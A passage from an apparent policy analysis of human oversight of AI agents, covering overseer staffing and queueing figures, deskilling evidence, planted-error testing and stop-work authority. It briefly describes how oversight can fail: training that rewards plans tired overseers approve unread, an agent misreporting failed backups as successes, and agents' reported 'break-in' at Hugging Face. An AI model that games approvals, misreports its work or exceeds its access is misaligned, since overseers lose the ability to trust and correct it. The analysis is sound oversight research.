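Pipeline companies have more freedom. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) wrote its control-room rules in 2009, as 49 CFR 192.631 for gas and 195.446 for hazardous liquids. PHMSA (2009) requires companies to define controllers' responsibilities and give them the information, training and processes they need, which is in effect a capacity-securing duty. Under the text in the eCFR, each company sets its own maximum hours, but shifts must leave enough time off for eight hours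 of continuous sleep. A company may exceed its maximum in an emergency if safe operation requires it, but it must keep records showing that this was necessary. At least once a year, it must also check that controllers have enough time to analyse alarms and react to them. PHMSA (2018) makes clear that the rules apply wherever the control room is, so a company cannot avoid them by moving its controllers to another state.

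Except in emergencies, 14 CFR 65.47 bars US tower controllers from working more than ten hours in a row, or more than ten in any 24 without at least eight hours' rest, and requires 24 consecutive hours off every seven days. An eight-hour break does not leave time for eight hours of sleep, because the controller also has to drive home and back. In 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration announced that controllers would get ten hours off between shifts and twelve before a midnight shift. The US rule for passenger railways also distinguishes day work from night work, and it requires railways to submit certain schedules for approval, according to Safety+Health's *Rule establishes hours-of-service requirements for railroad workers*.

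### How to set a workload limit

A rested overseer can still have too much to do. The usual way to find out is a task analysis, and the NRC's guide for reviewing reactor staffing, NUREG-1791, lists what one should contain. A planner can turn it into a workload limit as follows:

1. List the tasks, including rare and difficult ones, and the conditions that make them harder, such as tiredness or a missing colleague.
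2. For each task, compare the time available with the time it takes. The guide calls for a statistical distribution of times or, failing that, a typical minimum and maximum, since an average hides the slow cases.
3. Record how often each task comes up and whether a person can do it alongside another.
4. Add up the times to find the share of each hour that the tasks occupy.
5. Decide how much of the hour to leave free for emergencies, and test the result with a real crew.

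Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, uses a limit of this kind when it simulates how much traffic a sector of airspace can handle. It treats controllers as overloaded when their tasks fill more than 70% of an hour, or 42 minutes. The server overseer's 30 reviews take 45 minutes, so by this standard she is slightly overloaded, and the company could comply by sending her 28 flags an hour instead.

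By the earlier formula for her queue, that would only reduce the share of reviews that finish too late from 43% to 37%. A limit on busy time protects people from exhaustion, but it does not ensure that they answer within five minutes. To ensure that, the company has to use the intervention window to calculate how many people it needs.

### What a second overseer changes

Suppose the company adds a second overseer, and both take flags from the same queue. Flags still arrive at 30 an hour, and each overseer can review 40 an hour.

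1. One flag is in hand 30/40 = 0.75 times as often as none. With two flags in hand, both overseers are working and finish 80 reviews an hour between them, so this happens 30/80 = 0.375 times as often as one flag. Each further flag is less likely by the same factor.
2. Adding these up, both overseers are busy 20% of the time. A new flag therefore has an 80% chance of immediate attention, compared with 25% when the first overseer worked alone.
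3. A flag that gets immediate attention is late only if its own review takes more than five minutes, which has a probability of exp(−40 × 5/60), or 3.6%.
4. A flag that has to wait does so for 72 seconds on average. Its chance of being late, with its own review included, is 11.6%.
5. The overall share of late reviews is 0.80 × 3.6% + 0.20 × 11.6%, or about 5%.

| Overseers | Flags that have to wait | Average time from flag to finished review | Reviews that finish too late |
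|---|---|---|---|
| One | 75% | 6 minutes | 43% |
| Two, each with half the servers | 38% | 2 minutes 24 seconds | 12% |
| Two, sharing one queue | 20% | 1 minute 45 seconds | 5% |
| Three, sharing one queue | 4% | 1 minute 32 seconds | 4% |

With a second overseer, late reviews fall from 13 an hour to 1.5 an hour. How the two divide the work matters a good deal, because if each covers only her own half of the servers, one may have a queue while the other has nothing to do. A third overseer reduces late reviews by almost nothing on an ordinary day, since most of those that remain are late because the reviews themselves take a long time.

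A 30-minute undo period would make even fewer reviews late than a second overseer does, without hiring anyone, but it would not shorten the time during which a bad change does damage. The second overseer cuts that time by 70%. She also makes it possible for one overseer to take a lunch break while the other works, though the one working then has to handle the whole queue alone, as before.

The same thing happens in an emergency. If an outage keeps one overseer on the phone for half an hour, the other works alone just when harmful changes are most likely. The NRC's 2026 guidance warns of a similar conflict in reactor crews, where a senior operator who has to take control actions or answer outside enquiries may lose sight of the whole plant. It accepts a response time of ten minutes for an engineer who advises the crew from elsewhere. On the servers, ten minutes is twice the undo period, so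 any reserve overseer would have to be in the room or very close to it.

Reviewing all 600 changes would keep 15 people constantly busy, and their queue would still grow whenever several reviews ran long. With 17 people, about 5% of reviews would be late. Covering each post around the clock takes five employees, so 17 posts would require a staff of 85 to watch one agent. Few companies would pay for that, and many of the 85 would soon approve changes without reading them.

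### Whether hour limits reduce errors

The best experiments on working hours come from hospitals, where junior doctors traditionally worked shifts of 24 hours or more. *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) reports a trial that randomly assigned first-year doctors to the traditional schedule or to one without such long shifts. The doctors made 136 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 100 on the shorter one.

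Larger trials have been less encouraging. *National Cluster-Randomized Trial of Duty-Hour Flexibility in Surgical Training* (Bilimoria et al., 2016) compared 117 US surgical training programmes, some of which could waive the limits on shift length and on rest between shifts. Patients died or had serious complications after 9.1% of operations in the flexible programmes and 9.0% in the others. All the programmes kept the 80-hour weekly limit, so the trial tested only the additional limits, which made no measurable difference to patients.

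A trial in six children's intensive care units found more serious errors when doctors worked shorter shifts. *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan et al., 2020) reports 97 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the schedule without long shifts and 79 on the schedule with them. But each doctor on the shorter schedule also had more patients, 8.8 on average instead of 6.7, and the increase in errors disappeared when the researchers adjusted for this.

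The adjustment was statistical, so the extra patients are a likely but unproven explanation. Still, a deployer that shortens overseers' shifts should also add overseers. Otherwise, those on duty would be better rested but would each have more flags to handle, and even a small increase makes a queue that is already 75% full much worse.

### Remote assistants for driverless cars

Driverless taxis already have something like a control room. When a car's software can't resolve a situation, such as a lorry blocking its lane, it sends a query to a human *remote assistant*, who answers it or suggests a route, and the car still does the driving.

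In 2023 Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed, said that it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars and that its cars received help 2–4% of the time. An assistant covering 20 cars that each received help 3% of the time would be busy for 36 minutes an hour. In February 2026 Waymo told US Senator Ed Markey that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Waymo's assistants would be busier than Cruise's in this example if its cars received help more than about 1.4% of the time.

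Such averages hold only while the cars need help at different times. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but some sent a request for confirmation first, and so many requests arrived at once that assistants fell behind. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. The server overseers also fall behind, on a smaller scale, when many flags arrive at once.

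Regulators of driverless cars have mostly specified what remote staff must be able to do and let companies decide how many to employ. Since July 2026, a California law, AB 1777, has required companies to provide a voice link through which emergency workers can reach a remote operator, and to direct their cars away from an area within two minutes of an official order. Germany requires a qualified "technical supervisor" who can switch a vehicle off and approve manoeuvres it proposes. Neither law limits how many cars one person may supervise. By contrast, the December 2023 guidelines from China's transport ministry allow cities to let fully driverless taxis operate with remote safety officers, each responsible for at most three cars.

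The ratios of three and 43 cars per person are for different jobs. Someone with three cars can watch them and may notice a mistake that a car has not detected, whereas someone with 43 can only answer requests for help and never learns of such a mistake. Waymo's assistants are like a reviewer in the server case who handles the flagged changes but cannot see the 570 unflagged ones. One person for 43 cars may be enough for that work, but it is poor evidence that one person can oversee 43 AI agents.

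### What a binding ratio would have to count

Control rooms have an advantage over AI deployers because a reactor changes little from year to year and engineers have studied most of what can go wrong with it. Even so, the NRC no longer relies only on fixed staffing numbers. According to its 2026 guidance, the 1983 staffing table was designed for large water-cooled reactors and could require too many or too few operators at a new type of plant. Under eCFR's *§ 53.730 Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel*, companies that build such plants can propose their own crews. Where safety depends on what operators do, they must support the numbers with human factors analysis, and the NRC must approve the plan. The NRC had earlier let the reactor company NuScale do without a separate engineering adviser on each shift, partly because tests of the proposed crew and an analysis of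 its tasks supported the change.

A deployer could prepare the same kind of plan, but an update to the agent might make it obsolete within weeks. If a new version produced 36 flags an hour instead of 30, the share of late reviews would rise from 43% to 72% with a single overseer, but only from 5% to 6% with two overseers sharing a queue. Spare capacity is therefore more valuable to an AI deployer than to a reactor operator, and the deployer should repeat the analysis before each significant release goes live.

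The company can also start another copy of the server agent in seconds, but finding and training another overseer takes months. A useful rule would limit the number of agents running according to how many overseers are present. If an overseer went home ill, the company would have to slow the agents or stop some of them, just as a nuclear plant may not run its reactor without an operator at the controls.

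The number of agents per overseer is a poor measure of oversight capacity, although it would be the simplest ratio to write into law. With one agent and one overseer, 43% of reviews are late, but with two agents and two overseers sharing a queue, 23% are late, even though the ratio is the same. One agent may also do in a minute what another does in a day. Flags per overseer would be a better measure of an overseer's work, but a company could meet a limit on flags by making its filter less sensitive. Halving the flags would let overseers finish their reviews on time, but more harmful changes would go through unseen.

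A binding ratio would therefore have to measure workload by the agent's actions, weighted by the harm they could do, and include a sample of those that the filter passed. For staffing, it should count only people who are on shift, within their hours and free of other duties. Training and keeping up skills also take people away from the desk, which is one reason for the NRC's five rotations. The inspector could then check the share of reviews that finish within the intervention window, which the company can calculate from its logs. Overseers under pressure could improve that figure by reading less, so the inspector would still need to test them with planted changes.

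## Training and keeping skills

Suppose the server overseer spent eight years as one of the company's administrators before the agent arrived. She can judge its changes because she used to make such changes, and she learned from her own mistakes which settings break others. Now the agent does that work, so the longer she holds the post, the longer she has gone without the practice that qualified her for it. If the company trains her only once, before she starts, it meets its duty only for a while.

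### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in process plants and aircraft cockpits. Engineers automate what they can and leave operators to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Skills fade without use. Knowledge of how a plant behaves also develops only through practice and feedback, so classroom teaching alone does little.
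2. Automation takes away the practice. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one.
3. Operators have to take over when something is wrong, which demands more skill than ordinary running.
4. The better the automation works, the less often they take over. The most successful systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training.

The loss of skill can stay hidden for years, because the first people to monitor an automated plant used to run it by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that such plants were "riding on" these operators' skills, which later generations could not be expected to have. If the server company hires its next overseer straight from university, she will have no skill from earlier manual work to maintain.

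### The case for AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a feedback loop that could worsen the problem. Developers often train AI models on people's reactions to them. A tired overseer may approve a weak plan because it reads well, when an alert one might have withheld approval. If the developer counts every approval as a success, training rewards confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, whether or not anyone intends it, and these make overseers even less careful.

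The loop is a plausible prediction, but Mitchell and colleagues do not show that any deployed agent has gone through all of it. Developers could interrupt it by checking approvals against a separate measure of how well people are reviewing, as the paper recommends.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent carries out a plan of many steps that the user has to follow as it runs. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Their other evidence, from users' own reports and from brain activity during essay writing, is weaker because neither shows a lasting loss of ability.

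Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they point out that people need judgement to use an explanation and that no display relieves exhaustion. In the server case, a clearer log of a permissions change helps only someone who knows what the permission does.

The remaining objection is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. One reply is that such AI depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training on users' preferences cannot be relied on to produce it, because users tend to prefer fluent and agreeable output. Agents could still become reliable in some other way, but as long as a company relies on an overseer to catch mistakes, she needs the skills to catch them.

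### Measured loss of skill

The best-known measurement of how using AI affects doctors' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared 795 examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after.

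AI may not have caused the fall in detection rates. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and these patients may have differed from earlier ones. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls, as one would expect if those initial rates had been unusually high by chance.

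Critics cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) add that the number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly, which they say is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But the number did fall by 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, almost the same proportion as the detection rate, which weakens this criticism. The number of advanced adenomas found did not fall at all, but these are so rare that the data cannot rule out a drop of nearly half.

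*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports no lasting loss of skill in a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they had AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate was 31.9% before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterwards, and the difference between the before and after rates could be due to chance.

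The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the time the last measurements began, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may therefore be temporary. That would not help the server company much, because its overseer has to catch mistakes, or take over, while she is still used to the agent doing the work.

Neither study is conclusive. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines deskilling as making worse decisions without AI than if one had never used it. Comparing the same doctors before and after AI is introduced cannot show this, because other things change in the meantime. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, and Budzyń and colleagues themselves describe their work as a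 way to generate hypotheses.

Randomised experiments deal with this problem better, but they have been short. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In the better-controlled of two such experiments, these participants solved 71% of the remaining problems, compared with 77% for participants who never had the assistant. The loss was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked for answers, who solved 65%. Those who had asked for hints did about as well (76%) as people without AI. Ten or fifteen minutes is too little time to forget fractions, so the difference probably reflects effort more than skill.

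*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) is more relevant to new overseers because it studied people learning a new skill rather than losing an old one. In the experiment, 52 software developers completed tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. Using the assistant reduced scores on a later quiz by 17%, although participants who asked it for explanations or worked through the concepts themselves tended to do well.

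Knowing the underlying work seems to help people catch an agent's mistakes. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, hid defects in code that an AI agent wrote for 36 participants. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The groups were small, with six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the result suggests that overseers cannot replace skill in the underlying work just by spending more time with the agent.

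### Why companies let skill go

A company may neglect practice even if it counts every cost correctly. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation whose staff use an automatic checker to help find errors, much as the server overseer relies on her filter. While the checker works, an extra hour of human practice adds less if the checker is better, so the organisation pays for less practice. In their simulation, improving the checker raises the share of errors caught from 86.8% to 99.3%. But when the checker first fails, staff who had the better one catch only 21.5% of errors, while staff who had the worse one catch 75.0%.

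These figures depend on assumed costs and rates of forgetting, but an organisation can let skills lapse without being careless. The organisation in the model pays for all the harm it causes and still lets them lapse, because extra skill prevents few further errors while the better checker is working. The duty to keep overseers competent should therefore include a minimum level of skill, which the company must maintain even when it calculates that less would be cheaper. In the simulation, requiring at least 50% detection during a failure adds about 15% to costs with the best checker and nothing with the two weaker ones.

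A company also cannot wait for a failure and then retrain people. Suppose skill fades by 10% a month and new training takes four months to help. If an overseer has just enough skill when the filter fails, three months later she will have 73% of the skill she needs. To remain skilled enough until the training takes effect, she would have to start with 37% more than the minimum.

The company needs less reserve skill if it can safely halt the agent and wait. It can also tell overseers to undo changes on weaker suspicion than usual during a failure. In Gan and Gan's simulation, letting staff wrongly reject 20% of harmless items instead of 5% raises the detection rate from 21.5% to 50.6%.

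### Working without the AI

The most direct way to keep a skill is to use it. The server overseer could spend four hours every two weeks making changes by hand on less important servers. That would take 5% of her working time, and a colleague would have to cover her queue.

The evidence that people need regular practice to keep their skills comes mainly from aviation. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total experience did. The study was observational, so better pilots may have chosen to practise more. US rules already set a minimum for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to the job.

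Such practice becomes a formality when nobody checks that it happens. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually, but in 2016 government auditors found that the agency lacked a good way to determine how often pilots did so. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose scheduled practice with the AI switched off and separate checks of doctors' performance with and without it. If AI does improve detection, doctors are more likely to miss something in patients examined on practice days, which is a reason to practise on low-risk cases or in simulation.

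A less demanding exercise is to have the overseer record her judgement of a change before she sees the agent's explanation. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this mainly to prevent the explanation from influencing her, but it also gives her practice during ordinary work. Because it lengthens each review, the company should ask for it only on a sample of flagged changes.

### Simulated failures

Simulation lets people practise responding to events that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. US reactor operators must rehearse specified abnormal events every year, on a simulator where necessary. Gan and Gan cite medical education research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training.

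Bainbridge thought that a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a plant, but that fast, accurate reactions required a realistic one. A server company can make a realistic simulator by copying a server, which costs far less than a power company's replica control room. It could replay a past incident on the copy and give the overseer five minutes to find the bad change, stop the agent and restore the records. Staff time and writing new scenarios would cost more than the copy.

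If the company runs the same scenario every year, staff will memorize it. Simulations also can't include faults that nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general diagnostic strategies instead of fixed responses. Exercises can turn into surveillance if managers keep the recordings and use them in pay reviews. Overseers who expect that will avoid trying anything they might get wrong.

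### Planted errors

Airports already use planted errors to test the staff who screen bags by X-ray. Software adds the image of a weapon to the scan of a real bag and notifies the screener immediately afterwards that it was a test. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training.

Overseers need such tests because they are poor judges of their own performance. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants missed 43 of 71 hidden defects, and rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of those cases. Feedback may help. Participants fixed 28% of the defects in the first round and 51% after seeing their results, though they had also had more practice. But alertness can fade quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only one of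 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. If overseers behave similarly, frequent small tests will do more good than an annual one.

Planting one change an hour would raise the server overseer's flags from 30 to 31 an hour and, by the earlier formula for her queue, her share of late reviews from 43% to 47%. The company should therefore reduce her other work while it tests her. It also has to count the harmless changes she rejects, because she could catch every planted change by rejecting everything.

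Even a large test measures an overseer's detection rate only roughly. Suppose an overseer catches half of all errors and wrongly rejects 5% of harmless changes. By Gan and Gan's estimate of the sampling error, a test with 100 errors and 100 harmless changes would place her detection rate only between about 31% and 69%. Reviewing those 200 changes would take her five hours.

The choice of errors to plant matters just as much. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the share of participants who fixed a defect ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so a company could get almost any result it wanted by planting easy or hard defects. Planted errors may also be unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that visible flaws in the projected images could make the airport tests less useful. An overseer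 might learn to spot the tests without getting better at finding real mistakes.

Planted errors carry the greatest risk of surveillance, because they produce a score for each person. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers may reuse this data to evaluate performance, and that people will try to raise their scores once the scores have consequences. They suggest responding to a missed error with a break, a change of task or retraining. Bainbridge warned that operators will stop trusting a system if someone artificially makes it fail more often. The company should therefore tell overseers in advance that it plants errors, and reveal each one right after the overseer's decision.

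### Training in the system's typical mistakes

Overseers can also study how a particular agent tends to go wrong. For example, the server agent might often describe permission changes as routine or report success when a backup has failed. A two-hour session with 20 real examples costs little, but the company has to repeat it whenever an update changes the agent's behavior.

The evidence for this method is limited. Gan and Gan cite a review that found training and instructions had not prevented automation bias, so a general warning to be careful is unlikely to achieve much. Practice on specific mistakes with immediate feedback is more promising, as the second-round improvement in Dissanayake and colleagues' study suggests. Such practice involves little surveillance, but it easily turns into slides that staff click through once a year. It can also draw attention away from mistakes it doesn't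 cover, which is a reason to include some unfamiliar ones in the exercises.

### Who owes what

The provider sees its agent's failures across many customers, while each deployer sees only the failures in its own use. The provider should therefore disclose the failure patterns it knows about and update the list with every release, so that deployers don't each have to discover the same failures through accidents. It should also supply practice material, such as past mistakes with customers' data removed and a version of the agent that can replay them safely.

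The deployer must give overseers paid time to practice, with someone else covering the queue, and should not count those hours against their output. The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* argues that practice without the AI should be an institutional requirement and not depend on individuals' good intentions. This is right, because an overseer with 30 flags an hour cannot find the time herself. A deployer that lets practice lapse also loses its own ability to oversee the AI, just as it would by deleting its rollback tool. The AI Act requires overseers to have the necessary competence and training but does not specify how they should keep that competence once AI does the routine work.

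The overseer, in turn, has to use the training she gets. If she skips the exercises or lets a colleague answer the test cases, she is partly responsible for the skill she loses. She is not responsible if the company schedules her practice for Friday afternoon and then cancels it every week because the queue is full.

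## Authority to stop the system and protection from reprisal

Suppose the server company's overseer is well trained, keeps her skills, has time to read each flag and has a working stop command. One night she halts the agent because it seems to be deleting customers' accounts. The accounts turn out to be duplicates, and the halt delays a day's orders. Two months later the company decides not to renew her contract because of the halt. Her successor has the same stop command, but he hears why she left and will probably never use it.

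By Sterz and colleagues' standard, he still has the causal power to stop the agent, but the company has undermined his intentions, because protecting customers now conflicts with keeping his job. The customers are hardly safer than if the stop command were broken, and the company could have predicted this when it dismissed his predecessor.

Authority to stop a system has three parts, and an overseer may have one without the others:

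- *Formal authority* is a rule or job description under which she may stop the system. This is the least that the word "authority" in Article 26 of the AI Act can mean.
- *Practical authority* means that she can use the power at once, without a second signature and without a production target that counts against her. If the company expects her to keep the agent running 99.9% of the time, she has 43 minutes of stoppage a month, and a single half-hour halt uses most of it.
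- *Safety from punishment* means that she does not lose her job, her bonus or her better shifts afterwards because she stopped the system in good faith.

### Stop-work authority in hazardous industries

Oil refineries, chemical plants and offshore platforms have long experience with this problem. United Steelworkers' *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (2022), a guide by an American trade union, defines stop-work authority as the right to stop unsafe work until workers, union and management are satisfied that the hazard is gone. No general US law grants it. Federal safety rules protect workers who refuse imminently dangerous tasks, but the broader right usually comes from a company policy or a union contract. It works roughly as follows:

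1. *Someone stops the work.* Under the US offshore oil rule in the eCFR, anyone may do so when there is an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Everyone notified must comply immediately, and the person in charge of the work makes sure that it stops safely. California's refinery rule is narrower. Any employee may recommend shutting down a process unit, but the decision belongs to the operator in charge of the unit, who does not need management's permission.
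2. *The supervisor investigates with the worker.* Under a 2021 agreement at the Delaware City refinery, a disagreement goes up to the department manager and the president of the local union, who report to the refinery manager. In the meantime, the union guide advises, management should not give the job to someone more willing to do it.
3. *Someone decides to restart.* Offshore, this is the person with ultimate authority over the facility, who must put the decision in writing. An agreement at Chevron Phillips Chemical instead requires a consensus among the staff affected.
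4. *The company records the stop.* California refineries must keep a record of each shutdown and of each recommendation to shut down. The union guide also recommends looking for trends and sharing the lessons with all staff.

The Delaware City agreement protects workers' pay, seniority and benefits even if the job they stopped was safe. At the steel company Cleveland-Cliffs, an arbitrator can decide whether the worker acted in good faith and whether the danger was real. The company may not discipline anyone who acted in good faith, but it guarantees reimbursement of lost earnings only if the danger was real, so a worker who makes an honest mistake can still lose pay.

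The offshore rule gives all personnel the "responsibility and authority" to stop work. United Steelworkers objects to company policies that turn the right to stop work into an obligation, because managers can then blame workers for not stopping. This objection is weaker for the server overseer, whose job is to intervene. But her employer can fairly require her to stop the agent only if it has told her when to do so and gives her the information to recognise when that is. The union guide quotes the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who finds that many companies require operators to intervene without giving them such instructions or information.

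### How often workers use it

In 2010 the RAD Group, a safety consultancy, surveyed 2,600 workers, mostly in oil and gas services. These workers directly intervened in only 39% of the unsafe acts they saw, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Investigation Report* (2015). Yet 97% of workers the RAD Group surveyed felt they had stop-work authority, NASP's *60% of Safety Risks Go Unreported* reports. The workers who held back mainly worried that the other person would become angry or defensive, or doubted that they could stop the unsafe work effectively.

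These are workers' own accounts, and correcting a colleague is different from halting a whole process. Still, the gap between 97% and 39% suggests that formal authority does little on its own, and that much of the reluctance would remain even with a promise not to punish anyone.

Fear of dismissal matters more where workers are easy to replace. *Silica Hazards in Engineered Stone Countertop Production* reports interviews with 20 countertop workers in Los Angeles, some of whom described threats of firing or deportation after they asked for safer conditions. One had seen a colleague lose his job soon after saying the company should provide masks. These workers wanted protective equipment and had not tried to stop production, which would have cost their employers more.

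The Chemical Safety Board's own case is the closest to AI oversight, because workers had to decide with incomplete information whether to halt a running system. On 6 August 2012, a pipe was leaking at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. Staff removed its insulation to find the leak while the unit kept running, and the pipe then ruptured and caused a fire. Chevron's policy let anyone stop unsafe work. Several people recommended a shutdown, but nobody formally invoked the policy. One worker gave his opinion and walked away, leaving the decision to the head operator. Another suggested stopping to rethink the job, but a manager answered that it was an emergency. The worker gave in because, he told investigators, "I don't want to take any flack for stopping the job myself."

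Workers at the same refinery had stopped jobs over missing protective equipment, skipped steps and bad weather. The authority worked when stopping a job caused little disruption, but failed when it meant shutting down a major unit in front of managers who wanted to continue. Chevron accepted several of the findings but disputed the board's account of its safety culture, citing surveys in which employees and contractors said they felt supported (Insurance Journal, 2015). Both the board and Chevron may be right, since people can feel supported in general and still not want to be the one who shuts down the unit.

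The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that companies should not rely on stop-work authority as a safeguard, because workers have to use it when pressure is greatest and other barriers have failed. It recommended deciding in advance which conditions require a shutdown, and Chevron has since adopted such a protocol for leaks. The server company could likewise require the overseer to halt the agent whenever it deletes more than 1,000 customer records in a minute. She would then only have to check whether the agent had passed the limit, and a manager who objected would have to dispute the rule rather than her judgment. She should also help write the rule. A speaker quoted in the National Academies' *Barriers to Effective Worker Empowerment* (2018) argued that workers should take part in everything from engineering design to incident investigation, not only refuse unsafe work.

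Stopping work can also be routine. For *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021) spent three months at a water company and accompanied six repair crews. The crews often stopped jobs, usually by handing them to another crew. They found stopping easy when they could treat it as finding the best way to finish the job, and they did not think of it as a safety decision. Written procedures rarely led to a stop, because the next crew would have met the same obstacle.

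Handing over a leaking pipe costs much less than shutting down a refinery, and the finding comes from a single company. But it suggests a useful design in which the overseer could pass a task from the agent to an administrator, as well as stop the system. The overseer could do this without accusing anyone of running a dangerous system, and the work would still get done, provided the company kept administrators who could do it.

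### What the law protects

US nuclear workers have unusually strong protection. Under 10 CFR 50.7, an operator of a nuclear plant, or its contractor, may not dismiss or otherwise penalise employees for reporting possible safety violations to their employer or to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The rule also covers employees who refuse to take part in an unlawful practice, if they have told the employer what is unlawful about it. A worker has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order reinstatement, back pay and compensation. The Commission can also fine the operator or take action against its licence. An employer may still dismiss someone for legitimate reasons, so many cases are disputes about the employer's real reason.

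California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives similar protection to employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents at the companies that train the most powerful AI models. They may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

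In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened a channel for anonymous reports of breaches by providers of general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people from reprisal for reporting breaches of the AI Act. But the deployer's duty to give overseers authority over high-risk systems does not apply until December 2027, so an overseer who reports before then that she lacks this authority is not reporting a breach of that duty.

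Neither law fits an ordinary override at work. When the server overseer halts the agent over a suspicious permissions change, she discloses nothing. SB 53 does not cover her because her employer uses AI but does not train it. It would rarely help an overseer at a large AI developer either, because few overrides concern a catastrophe. Most American employers can dismiss staff for any reason the law does not forbid, so her protection has to come from her contract, a union agreement or company policy.

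Anonymous channels are also of little use to someone who works alone, because the log shows who stopped the agent. Staff in small hospital departments have a similar problem. A British radiographer quoted in *Workplace bullying, speak-up climate and perceived patient safety compromise among radiographers* wrote that "people are scared to report because everyone knows who raised the concern."

### The dismissals at OpenAI

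In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and gave no further details.

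The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, an independent evaluator the company had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The researchers also wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

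The three were researchers, not operators, and neither account involves anyone stopping a system, so the case is weak evidence about what happens to overseers who do. It is more relevant to what other employees expect to happen if they raise a concern. If they believe the researchers' account, they may hesitate to raise one even if OpenAI's account is true. An employer that dismisses safety staff for a legitimate reason therefore has an interest in letting someone independent confirm that reason.

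The case also shows a possible gap in SB 53. METR is a private non-profit organisation, and the law's list of protected recipients does not include outside evaluators. A researcher who told METR something the company wanted to keep private might have to rely on other laws, even if the information concerned a catastrophic risk.

### Overseers with the wrong incentives

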